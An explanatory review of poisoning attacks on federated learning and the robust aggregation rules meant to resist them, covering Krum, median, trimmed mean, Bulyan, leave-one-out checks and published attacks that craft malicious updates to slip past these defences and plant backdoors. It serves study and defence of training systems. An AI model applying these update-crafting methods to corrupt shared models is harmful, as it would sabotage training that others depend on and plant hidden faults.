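# Malicious updates in federated learning: local model poisoning, robust aggregation and leave-one-out monitoring

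## How federated training works and what a malicious worker can send

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on phone data, such as photos and typed messages, which is often too private or too large to upload. Organisations can have the same problem. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the example of hospitals that want a joint healthcare model without sharing their data with each other.

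The server never sees the training data, so it cannot confirm that an update came from honest training, and any participant can send arbitrary numbers. Since 2017, researchers have proposed ways to combine updates while tolerating some bad participants. Others then designed updates that degrade the shared model despite these methods, and some researchers turned to judging each update by what changes when the server leaves it out.

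### One round of training

A *worker* is a device or organisation that trains on its own data (many papers write "client"). It sends back an *update*, and the shared model is called the *global model*. A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples.

Fang and colleagues describe a round in three steps:

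1. The server sends the current global model w to the workers, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each worker i starts from w, trains on its own data, and sends back its local model w_i.
3. The server computes the next global model from the m local models: w = A(w_1, ..., w_m).

The function A is the *aggregation rule*. It is usually an average, and McMahan and colleagues weight each local model by the number of examples it was trained on.

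Workers send local models in some systems and gradients in others. A gradient g_i is the direction in which the loss on worker i's data rises fastest, so a training step moves the model the opposite way: w_i = w − α·g_i, where α is the step size. All workers start from the same global model w. If each takes one step with the same α, the average of their local models is w minus α times the average of their gradients, so the server gets the same new global model whether it receives local models or gradients.

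Fang and colleagues note that this equivalence also holds for the more robust rules they study. Going from gradients to local models multiplies every worker's numbers by the same factor and adds the same constant. The median and the trimmed mean (an average that drops the extremes) still use the same workers' values, because the middle values stay in the middle. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, depends only on distances, which all scale by the same factor. When workers take many steps before reporting, the difference w_i − w replaces the gradient and the argument is the same. The equivalence fails for rules that compare the angles between updates, because adding a constant to two vectors changes the angle between them.

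### Byzantine workers

A *Byzantine worker* is one that may send anything at all. The word comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who put a problem about unreliable computers in the form of a story. Divisions of an army surround a city, their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. (Lamport first made them Albanian, until Jack Goldberg reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

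Lamport and colleagues describe a problem in which loyal generals follow the agreed procedure and traitors may do anything. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, without letting a few traitors make that plan a bad one. If a traitor can send different messages to different generals, and messages can't be signed, this is possible only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

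Federated learning avoids the agreement part of the Byzantine generals problem because a single server computes one model for everybody. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that this server is reliable. The remaining problem is how to combine reports when some of them are false, and an honest majority can be enough to solve it. Lamport and colleagues named the majority vote and the median as natural ways to combine the generals' reports, and the median reappeared in machine learning 36 years later.

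The definition covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues include crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and skewed data samples alongside attackers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, adds bugs in the code that prepares the data, noisy labels and unreliable devices. *ASMR* (2025) tested one detector both on workers that deliberately corrupt their updates and on workers whose images contain artifacts. Faulty and malicious workers can look alike to the server, but faulty ones do not usually coordinate and do not adapt to the server's defences.

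### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can try to damage the global model in two ways. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the worker then trains on that data as the protocol prescribes. In *local model poisoning*, the attacker changes the update itself, and the worker may not train at all.

Data poisoning is strictly weaker than model poisoning, because an attacker who writes updates directly can send any update that poisoned data would produce. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* leaves open which altered updates an attacker could reproduce by changing data alone.

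Fang and colleagues compared data poisoning with directly altered updates. Their data poisoner knew every worker's data and used ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples. With 20 of 100 workers under its control and a plain average at the server, it raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier from 0.10 to at most 0.15. Altered updates raised the error rate to 0.54, even though that attacker knew only the data of its own 20 workers. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the ratio may not hold in other settings. The comparison also doesn't account for how many workers each attack can reach. Data poisoning needs no control over the training software, so far more workers may be open to it.

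Attacks also differ in their goals. An *untargeted attack* is meant to raise the model's error on all inputs until the model is useless. A *targeted attack*, or backdoor, changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of a model that labels green cars as birds but is otherwise accurate. Defences against untargeted attacks often miss backdoors because backdoors barely change overall accuracy.

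The boundary between targeted and untargeted attacks is not sharp, since an attack might spare one small group of users and ruin the model for everyone else. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still sorts attacks on performance this way, and lists attempts to extract private data from the model separately. The early robust aggregation rules, and most of the dispute about them, concern untargeted attacks.

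### What the attacker controls and what it knows

Calling an aggregation rule "robust" means little without describing the attacker. Fang and colleagues specify the attacker's goal, how many workers it controls, whether it knows the aggregation rule, and how much it knows about the other workers.

In this threat model, the attacker can control any number of workers below half, either by compromising real participants or by registering fake ones (a Sybil attack). The limit is one half because, if a coordinated majority sends false updates, the honest workers become the outliers, and a rule that uses only the updates cannot distinguish the honest group from the malicious one. Uncoordinated faults are a milder problem, since faulty workers may disagree with one another as much as with the honest workers, and *ASMR* suggests that its detector could therefore survive even a faulty majority.

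Several robust aggregation rules require the server's operator to state in advance how many workers may be bad. Yang and Imam (2025) point out in *Secure and Private Federated Learning* that operators often do not know this number.

The attacker may well know the aggregation rule, because a service provider might publish it to earn users' trust. An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to guess one, design its updates against that, and hope they also work against the real rule.

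An attacker with *full knowledge* sees every worker's data and update, while one with *partial knowledge* sees only those of the workers it controls. Fang and colleagues say that full knowledge is rarely realistic when the data sits on many separate devices, and they use it to estimate the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues assume full knowledge throughout and also let the Byzantine workers collude. This is the right choice for a proof because a guarantee against the stronger attacker also covers the weaker one. Even an attacker with partial knowledge sees the global model whenever one of its workers takes part, since the server has to send the model out for training.

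A worker's influence also depends on how often it takes part. When each round uses a few thousand phones out of hundreds of millions, a single compromised phone might contribute once or never. A hospital in a consortium typically contributes to every round, so it has far more influence and can adjust its behaviour as training goes on. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* accordingly treats the effect of one malicious participant as possibly negligible among phones but potentially enormous among organisations.

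### Why plain averaging fails

If nine honest workers send 1.0 for a parameter and a tenth worker sends −89, the sum is 9 − 89 = −80. The mean is therefore −8, far from the 1.0 that each honest worker sent.

The attacker can choose that result in advance. If there are m workers and it wants the mean to be u, its worker sends

w_m = m·u − (w_1 + ... + w_(m−1)).

In the example, the malicious worker sends 10 × (−8) − 9 = −89. The honest contributions cancel, leaving only u. The formula works on every parameter at once, so a single worker can determine the entire model.

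Weighting the workers does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack defeats every rule of the form λ_1·w_1 + ... + λ_m·w_m with fixed non-zero weights. The Byzantine worker subtracts what the others will contribute from the result it wants and divides by its own weight, so a worker with a smaller weight has to send larger numbers.

The exact formula requires full knowledge, since the attacker needs the sum of the other updates, but a rough estimate is enough to wreck the model. Suppose the attacker guesses that the average of the nine honest updates is 1.2 when it is really 1.0. It sends −80 − 9 × 1.2 = −90.8, and the mean is −8.18 instead of the target of −8. In general, the result misses the target by (m − 1)/m times the error in the guess.

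An update of −89 among nine 1.0s is easy to spot, and the median of the ten numbers is still 1.0. Malicious updates are harder to spot in real training because workers usually hold *non-identical data*, meaning that their datasets come from different distributions (people type different things and photograph different things), so honest updates also differ, sometimes by a lot. Instead of trying to move the average to −8, the attacker can send an update with about the same size and spread as the honest ones, accept a smaller effect, and do it again in the next round.

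### Two ways to respond

Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel a Byzantine worker's influence by setting its weight to zero, but would first have to identify that worker. Some defences avoid the need for identification by using an aggregation rule that limits how far any minority of workers can pull the result. Others check each update before using it. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, sort existing defences into these two groups and add that systems usually combine them.

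Many checks compare the updates with one another, but a more direct one compares the global models produced with and without a given worker. Let w be the model that the aggregation rule gives when worker i is included, and w_−i the model it gives when worker i is left out. The *leave-one-out impact* of worker i is the change from w_−i to w, measured either in the parameters, as w − w_−i, or in performance. Fang and colleagues measure performance by evaluating both models on a *validation set*, a small trusted dataset that the server holds, and taking the difference in error rate, E(w) − E(w_−i), or in loss, L(w) − L(w_−i). A positive difference means that including the worker made the model worse.

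Suppose the ideal value in the example is 1.0 and the loss is the squared distance from it. With all ten workers, the mean is −8 and the loss is 81. Without the malicious worker, the mean is 1.0 and the loss is 0, so that worker's impact is 81. If the server leaves out an honest worker instead, the mean falls to −9 and the loss rises to 100, so the honest worker's impact is −19.

Under plain averaging, the leave-one-out change in the parameters is (w_i − w)/(m − 1), which is the worker's distance from the mean, rescaled. It can detect outliers, but it can't show whether an unusual worker is harmful or merely has unusual data. The change in loss provides that information and can identify good workers as well as bad ones. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses it to select the most useful workers in each round, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means the worker helped.

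Leave-one-out monitoring requires the server to have a validation set of trusted examples that resemble the workers' data, and federated learning exists largely because servers do not have such data. In every round, the server also has to run the aggregation rule once more for each worker and evaluate each resulting model.

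## Robust aggregation rules and the room they left to attackers, 2017–2019

Suppose seven workers each send one number, the gradient for a single parameter. Six are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The seventh sends −50. The honest workers' average is 1.07, but the average of all seven is −6.23, so a server that averages the gradients will move the parameter in the wrong direction, and nearly six times as far as the honest average would.

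In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several aggregation rules that ignore the −50. By 2019, others had shown that these rules still accept less conspicuous updates that damage the model. In the formulas below, m is the number of workers, f is the number that may be Byzantine, and d is the number of model parameters.

### Krum

In one simple rule, the server adopts the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule withstands one Byzantine worker but not two.

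Suppose an eighth worker, also malicious, joins the seven in the example. The point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is always their average. The eighth worker therefore sends −6.23, the average of the other seven, which the first attacker has already pulled away from the honest updates. The average of all eight is still −6.23, so the server adopts the eighth worker's update.

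The server could instead look for the m − f updates that lie closest together. This resists distant updates better, but the number of groups to compare grows exponentially. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in a rule they named Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It compares each update only with its nearest neighbours:

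1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the m − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With seven workers and f = 1, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The neighbours of 1.0 are 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15. The next best value, 0.9, scores 0.18, and −50 scores above 10,000, so Krum picks 1.0. With the pair of attackers, eight workers and f = 2, Krum still picks 1.0, which again scores 0.15, while −6.23 scores about 205.

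Krum requires 2f + 2 < m, so it tolerates up to 48 Byzantine workers out of 100. The proof must cover the case in which Krum picks a Byzantine update, which can happen only if that update's score is no higher than any honest update's. Each honest update has f + 1 updates outside its set of neighbours, and at most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour, Byzantine or not, is therefore at least as close as some honest update, so the distances among honest updates limit how far the selected update can be from them.

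The guarantee itself concerns direction. Let g be the true gradient, and let σ be the standard deviation of an honest worker's gradient in each parameter, so that an honest gradient typically lies √d·σ away from g. Blanchard and colleagues assume that

η·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2·(m − f + [f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)] / (m − 2f − 2)).

Under this condition, Krum's average output has a positive inner product with g, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so a small enough step lowers the loss on average. The proof also bounds the size of the output, so an occasional huge one can't undo the progress.

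Under further assumptions about the loss and the step sizes, Blanchard and colleagues proved only that training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most about η·√d·σ. Inside that region, they wrote, Byzantine workers may exploit the noise in the honest gradients to bias the server's choice.

Krum also has practical drawbacks. The server must compare every pair of updates, which means 4,950 comparisons across all d parameters for 100 workers, and it then uses only one worker's update. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum several times, removing the winner each time, and averaging the winners. A variant usually called MultiKrum needs less computation because it computes the scores once and averages the updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left its robustness as an open question.

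MultiKrum became popular because it worked better in practice, but theoretical guarantees came years later. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) bounded the error of a slightly altered version. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum itself is robust. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

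### Median and trimmed mean

A server can also aggregate each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the workers' middle value for each parameter. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* removes the highest and lowest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. In the seven-worker example, the median is 1.0. Trimming one value from each end removes −50 and 1.5, leaving a mean of 4.9/5 = 0.98.

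Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate such rules could be. Surviving an attack is not enough, they point out, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers and learns nothing. They analysed a setting in which each of m workers holds n examples, all drawn from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the workers is Byzantine. They proved that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

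α/√n + 1/√(mn) = (1/√n)·(α + 1/√m).

This formula applies to losses with a single, well-defined minimum, and it leaves out constants and the number of parameters. The factor 1/√n is the noise in one worker's result, and averaging over m workers multiplies that noise by 1/√m. If ten of 100 workers are Byzantine, α and 1/√m are both 0.1, so the Byzantine workers add about as much error as the sampling noise. Recruiting another 900 workers would reduce the noise term, but the α term would stay the same if a tenth of them were also Byzantine.

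The trimmed mean matches this best possible rate. The median has an extra error term of 1/n, which matters only when workers have few examples each. But the median works with gradients that have more extreme values, and the operator doesn't need to know how many workers are Byzantine. For the trimmed mean, the operator must choose a β that is at least α, and a needlessly large β weakens the guarantee. Both rules tolerate a Byzantine fraction below one half, although the theorem for the median adds a further condition.

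Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y and trained as usual. With 2 of 40 workers Byzantine, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under averaging, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. With 1 of 10 workers Byzantine, the accuracy of a convolutional neural network fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under averaging, to 87.4% under the median and to 90.7% under the trimmed mean.

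These results show that a few bad workers can do a lot of harm without sending extreme values, and that both rules help. But the test was mild, because the Byzantine workers only poisoned their data by swapping labels and did not try to get past the rules.

The seven-worker example shows what a more careful attacker could do. The table gives the result when the malicious worker sends −50, and the lowest and highest results possible across all the numbers it could send.

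| Rule | Result with −50 | Range of results one attacker can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −6.23 | any value |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.14 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The three robust rules limit the attacker's influence to the range of the honest values, which is harmless here. But a moderate false value can be more effective than an extreme one. Krum still selects 1.0 when the attacker sends −50, but it selects the honest 0.9 when the attacker sends 0.7, a value that an honest worker also sent, because 0.9 then has closer neighbours.

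### What the guarantees leave out

Krum's condition is hard to meet because η is large. It is 4.2 in the seven-worker example, 36 for 100 workers with 20 Byzantine, and 59 for 25 workers with 11 Byzantine. The honest values in the seven-worker example have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and 4.2 × 0.27 is about 1.16, slightly more than the gradient of 1.07, so the theorem doesn't cover that example even though Krum gives a good answer.

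Workers can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on more examples, since the noise falls with the square root of the number of examples. If the noise from a single example is as long as the gradient, then with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, each honest worker needs about 1,300 examples per step to satisfy the condition. Later in training, when the gradient is a tenth as long, each needs about 130,000. The gradient goes to zero as the model approaches a minimum, so any fixed number of examples eventually becomes too few.

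Part of the problem was that the 2017 proof was loose. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) showed that, for a slightly altered Krum, the squared distance between the output and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where κ = 6·(1 + f/(m − 2f)). With m = 100 workers, f = 20 of them Byzantine, κ is 8. The corresponding factor in the 2017 proof, η², is about 1,300, although that proof measures distance from the true gradient. The newer factor is still at least 6, even with no Byzantine workers.

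Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median has a different gap. With d parameters and m workers, it requires the Byzantine fraction α, plus a term of roughly √(d·L/m) and a smaller term, to stay below one half, where L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the amount of data. If L is at least 1, the condition can hold only when there are more than four times as many workers as parameters. They trained their linear digit classifier, which has 7,850 parameters, with 40 workers. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d.

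The median's bound also has a hidden constant factor, which is about 4 when the left side of the condition stays one sixth below one half, and about 38 when the margin is only 0.01. A rule that in theory tolerates "up to half" of the workers being malicious may therefore guarantee very little when 45% of them are.

Some of the dependence on d comes from the rules themselves. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption that limits only how much the gradients vary in any one direction. If a fraction ε of the workers is Byzantine, the best achievable error is of order σ√ε, while the median and the trimmed mean can do no better than σ√(εd). For a model with a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000.

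For federated learning, the biggest omission is non-identical data. Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. both assume that honest gradients come from a single distribution, so that honest workers differ only by chance. Workers with different kinds of data have different gradients even when each uses all of its examples, so larger batches can't remove this part of the spread.

The median can then be wrong without any attacker. If five honest workers send 0 and four send 1, the average is 0.44 but the median is 0, so the four workers have no effect on the model. If the −50 in the example had come from an honest hospital with unusual patients, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum would all have given the same results.

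### Large errors in a single parameter, and Bulyan

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) made the first major criticism of Krum. Krum measures the distance between whole updates, and in a model with many parameters this distance can hide a very large error in a single parameter.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the values honest workers send for each one have a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared distance from an honest update to the honest average is about 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100, so the distance is about 10. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 200, because both deviate from the average.

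Suppose an update equals the honest average in every parameter except one, where it is off by 5, or 500 standard deviations. Its squared distance to a typical honest update is about 100 + 25 = 125, which is less than the 200 between two honest updates. Krum will therefore select it over any honest update. The error Krum allows in a single parameter grows with √d, because the ordinary noise in all the other parameters increases the distance between honest updates.

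An update can be close to the honest ones overall without being close to them in every parameter, so an attacker can do damage that Krum's convergence theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem guarantees only that training ends where the gradient is small, and a neural network's loss has many such places, some of which correspond to useless models. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore argued that "convergence is not enough".

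They built an attack on this principle, tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and described its effectiveness as "strong to utmost". The networks had about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and about a million for CIFAR-10, so even these small models left an attacker plenty of room.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that outputs a single worker's update, including Krum, can withstand faults that corrupt different parameters in different workers' updates. Suppose seven workers each send seven numbers, and each worker has one corrupted number, always in a different position. Any rule that adopts one worker's whole update will adopt a corrupted number. The median of each parameter remains reliable because six of its seven values are good.

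El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with a rule called Bulyan, which filters whole updates first and individual parameters afterwards. *FedGraM* (2025), which describes a later defence, sets out the two stages:

1. The server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly. Each time it moves the selected update into a separate set, until the set contains m − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected updates and averages the m − 4f values closest to that median.

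Bulyan's first stage removes updates that are far from the others overall. Its second stage limits the influence of an extreme value for one parameter in an otherwise normal update. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers so that honest updates are a majority of the selected set even if all f Byzantine updates are selected. The median of each parameter then lies within the range of the honest values. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces how far an attacker can shift each parameter to the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters.

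Bulyan's protection holds against at most 24 Byzantine workers out of 100, half as many as Krum tolerates. Bulyan also discards most of the honest workers' information. With 51 workers and f = 12, it selects 27 updates but averages only 3 values for each parameter. The result is noisier than an average over all the honest workers, and El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that training requires larger batches. Fang and colleagues add that Bulyan does not scale well, because the server runs Krum many times in every round (27 times in this example).

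### Small shifts in every parameter

Bulyan was designed to defend against large errors in a few parameters. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) instead made small changes to all the parameters. They targeted the assumption, shared by earlier attacks and defences, that an attacker must change some parameters by a large amount to do any harm.

Honest workers' values differ by chance, so a robust rule has to accept a normal amount of variation, and an attacker can stay within that range. Honest workers' errors point in random directions and tend to cancel out, but malicious workers all shift their values in the same direction in every round, so their errors accumulate.

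Such an update can also score better under Krum than any honest one. If honest values have a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters, two honest updates have a squared distance of about 2dσ². An update that differs from the honest average by exactly σ in every parameter has the same squared distance from an honest update, dσ² + dσ². With a smaller shift, it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, because no honest update is near the average in all of a million parameters.

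The attack does not require full knowledge. All workers draw their data from the same distribution, as the defences assume, so the attacker can reliably estimate the average and the spread from the workers it controls.

Baruch and colleagues first measured the effect of a shift when every worker applies it and the server simply averages the updates. On MNIST, a shift of half a standard deviation lowered a digit classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0%, and a shift of one and a half lowered it to 77.8%. On CIFAR-10, half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. They attribute the larger drop to the harder task, where honest workers' updates vary more and a shift of one standard deviation is therefore a larger change.

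They then divided the training data among 51 workers, some of them controlled by the attacker. In the main CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. A separate test used 12 malicious workers and a much smaller shift to plant a backdoor, which makes the model choose the attacker's label when an image contains a patch of bright pixels. The table shows both results. Baruch and colleagues report the damage as a percentage of the original accuracy, so the resulting accuracies are approximations calculated from 59.6%.

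| Rule | Loss of accuracy (share of original) | Resulting accuracy | Success of the backdoor in the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests. When a fifth of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum may adopt a malicious update whole, which leaves the honest workers no influence in that round. It lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were malicious. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can raise the share of malicious updates. If all 12 malicious updates out of 51 survive that stage, they make up 44% of the remaining 27.

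Averaging is still unsafe, since one worker sending extreme values can control it completely. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule is in use could have one worker attack averaging this way and the others attack the robust rules. How the rules rank against backdoors also depends on the settings. In another MNIST test with a larger shift, the backdoor succeeded every time against plain averaging.

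The experiments used small networks, and the models had low accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, so the size of the losses may not carry over to better models. But the identical data makes the finding stronger, because the defences should work best in that setting. Non-identical data would increase the spread of honest updates and give the attacker more room.

Baruch and colleagues thought attacks that only ruin the model were less interesting than backdoors, partly because the operator would notice. They wrote that the server could then block groups of workers and observe the effect on training. This is essentially a leave-one-out test, although they did not try it.

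### Updates that reverse the direction of training

An aggregate can be close to the true gradient and still point against it. If the true gradient for a parameter is 0.05 and the server computes −0.05, the error is only 0.1, but the parameter moves the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used this observation in *Fall of Empires* to build an attack they called inner product manipulation. It is designed to make the inner product between the aggregate and the true gradient negative, so that a training step raises the loss.

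The seven-worker example shows why the attack gets easier as training goes on. Subtracting 1.0 from every honest value simulates a nearly trained model. The honest workers then send −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.07. The spread is the same as before, and the attacker can still shift the result just as far. A malicious worker that sends a very low number makes the trimmed mean −0.02, and one that sends −0.3 makes Krum pick −0.1. Both results have the wrong sign, although they are within 0.2 of the honest average.

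Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for the median in the worst case, where Byzantine workers are just short of a majority. If the Byzantine workers all send very low values, the median is the lowest honest value. The attack is always possible when the true gradient in every parameter is smaller than σ/√(m − f − 1), where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the honest values in any parameter. With m = 25 workers, f = 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ. As training converges, the true gradient approaches zero but the noise remains, so the gradient eventually falls below the threshold.

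In an example from the paper, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the value with the lowest score. Each Byzantine value has two neighbours at distance zero, so its score is only 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

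The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, and averaged each result over ten runs. Training proceeded normally at first. Then some workers, 12 in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum, began to send the average of the honest workers' gradients with its sign reversed, multiplied by a chosen factor. The median failed when they sent reversed gradients, and training stalled when they sent zeros. Krum failed when the reversed gradients were small or of normal size, but it rejected large ones.

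That difference explains why earlier tests looked reassuring. According to Xie and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues had also tried a reversed gradient, but had scaled it up so much that it became an outlier, which Krum easily detects. Yin and colleagues swapped labels, which probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones, and such values largely cancel out in a median.

As Xie and colleagues note, the attack does not contradict the earlier theorems. They describe previous guarantees as mostly limits on distance, but Krum's guarantee already includes a positive inner product with the true gradient. That guarantee requires the noise to be small compared with the gradient, and this condition fails here. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, the gradient would have to be 59 times as long as the noise. The experiments used the largest number of Byzantine workers that each rule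 allows, 12 of 25 for the median and 11 of 25 for Krum, so they provide less evidence about small groups of attackers than Baruch and colleagues' tests do.

Xie and colleagues proposed calling an aggregation rule Byzantine-tolerant only if the expected inner product between its output and the true gradient is never negative. This is a useful minimum, but a server that always outputs zero would satisfy it. Training also has to make progress, which requires the gradient to be large enough relative to the noise in the workers' updates. Later methods reduce this noise by using momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds.

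## Updates crafted against a known aggregation rule, 2020

Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each designed one kind of malicious update and tried it on several aggregation rules. An attacker who knows the server's rule can instead work out which updates would do the most damage under it. In a paper presented at the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium, Fang and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. They solved it exactly for the trimmed mean and approximately for Krum, and reused the trimmed-mean solution against the median.

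### The attacker's objective

Let w be the global model that the server would compute in a given round if every worker were honest. Let w′ be the global model it computes after the malicious workers have replaced their local models. The attacker chooses the replacements to maximise

s^T(w − w′).

Here s has one entry for each parameter, which is +1 if the parameter would have risen in this round without the attack and −1 if it would have fallen. The expression multiplies each parameter's difference by its entry in s and adds up the results. The sum is large when the attack holds parameters back or moves them in the opposite direction.

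Suppose a model has two parameters, currently 0.40 and 0.30, and honest training would change them to 0.50 and 0.20. Then s = (1, −1). If the attack produces 0.45 and 0.28 instead, the differences (honest minus attacked) are 0.05 and −0.08, and the objective is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. If it produces 0.60 and 0.10, the new model is further from the honest one, but the objective is −0.20, because the attack has moved both parameters further in the direction that honest training would move them.

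Fang and colleagues also tried the simpler goal of maximising the total distance between w and w′, whatever the direction. They compared the two goals on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified.

| Rule | No attack | Maximise distance | Maximise distance against the training direction |
|---|---|---|---|
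| Krum | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Against the trimmed mean and the median, maximising distance alone produced slightly better models than no attack. The seven-worker example shows how this can happen. The six honest gradients are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. If the seventh worker honestly sent 1.0, the trimmed mean would be 1.04. A very low value from that worker changes it to 0.98, and a very high value changes it to 1.14. An attacker maximising only distance chooses 1.14, which makes the server take a larger step in the right direction.

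The trimmed mean and the median allow only small shifts in each round, so an attacker has to make the shifts add up over many rounds, which happens only if they consistently oppose training. Krum instead selects a single local model as the global model. If it selects a malicious model, that model can be far from the honest ones in every parameter at once, which is probably why distance alone was enough to defeat Krum.

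At the same time, Xie and colleagues developed an attack that also concerns direction. It measures direction by the inner product with the true gradient, so parameters with large gradients dominate the measure. In the objective here, s contains only signs, so a shift of a given size counts equally in every parameter.

### Inconspicuous values against the trimmed mean and the median

In the previous section, the malicious worker sent −50, and the trimmed mean of the seven values was 0.98. If it sends 0.6 instead, the server removes 0.6 and 1.5 and averages the same five values, so the result is still 0.98. The median is 1.0 in both cases. A value just below the lowest honest one therefore does as much harm as an extreme one, and is much harder to recognise as malicious.

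This is the best possible attack on the trimmed mean for the objective above. For each parameter, all malicious workers send values just beyond the honest range, on the side that opposes training. The server trims these values, but it also trims the same number from the other end, and those all come from honest workers. With 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and 20 values trimmed from each end, the server discards the 20 malicious values and the 20 honest values that would have moved the parameter furthest in the right direction, then averages the remaining 60.

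If the 80 honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of those 60 lies about 0.42σ from the honest average. Under the same attack, the median moves by about 0.3σ. These shifts only slow the model down in early training, when workers largely agree on the direction, but a parameter moves the wrong way when its average honest change is smaller than the shift.

An attacker with full knowledge can see the honest range and direction, but one with partial knowledge has to estimate them from the local models its own workers would have sent if they had been honest. In one test by Fang and colleagues of the trimmed mean, with a neural network on MNIST, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 workers and 76% with 100. A wrong guess helps training, so if all shifts are equally large, 76% correct guesses have about half the net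 effect of full knowledge (76% − 24% = 52%).

### Getting Krum to select a malicious model

To attack Krum, the malicious workers must get one of their local models selected. Fang and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways. They considered only models of the form

w_1′ = w_old − λ·s,

where w_old is the global model that the server sent out at the start of the round. Every parameter then moves by the same amount λ against the training direction, and the attacker looks for the largest λ that Krum will accept. They also placed the other malicious models very close to w_1′.

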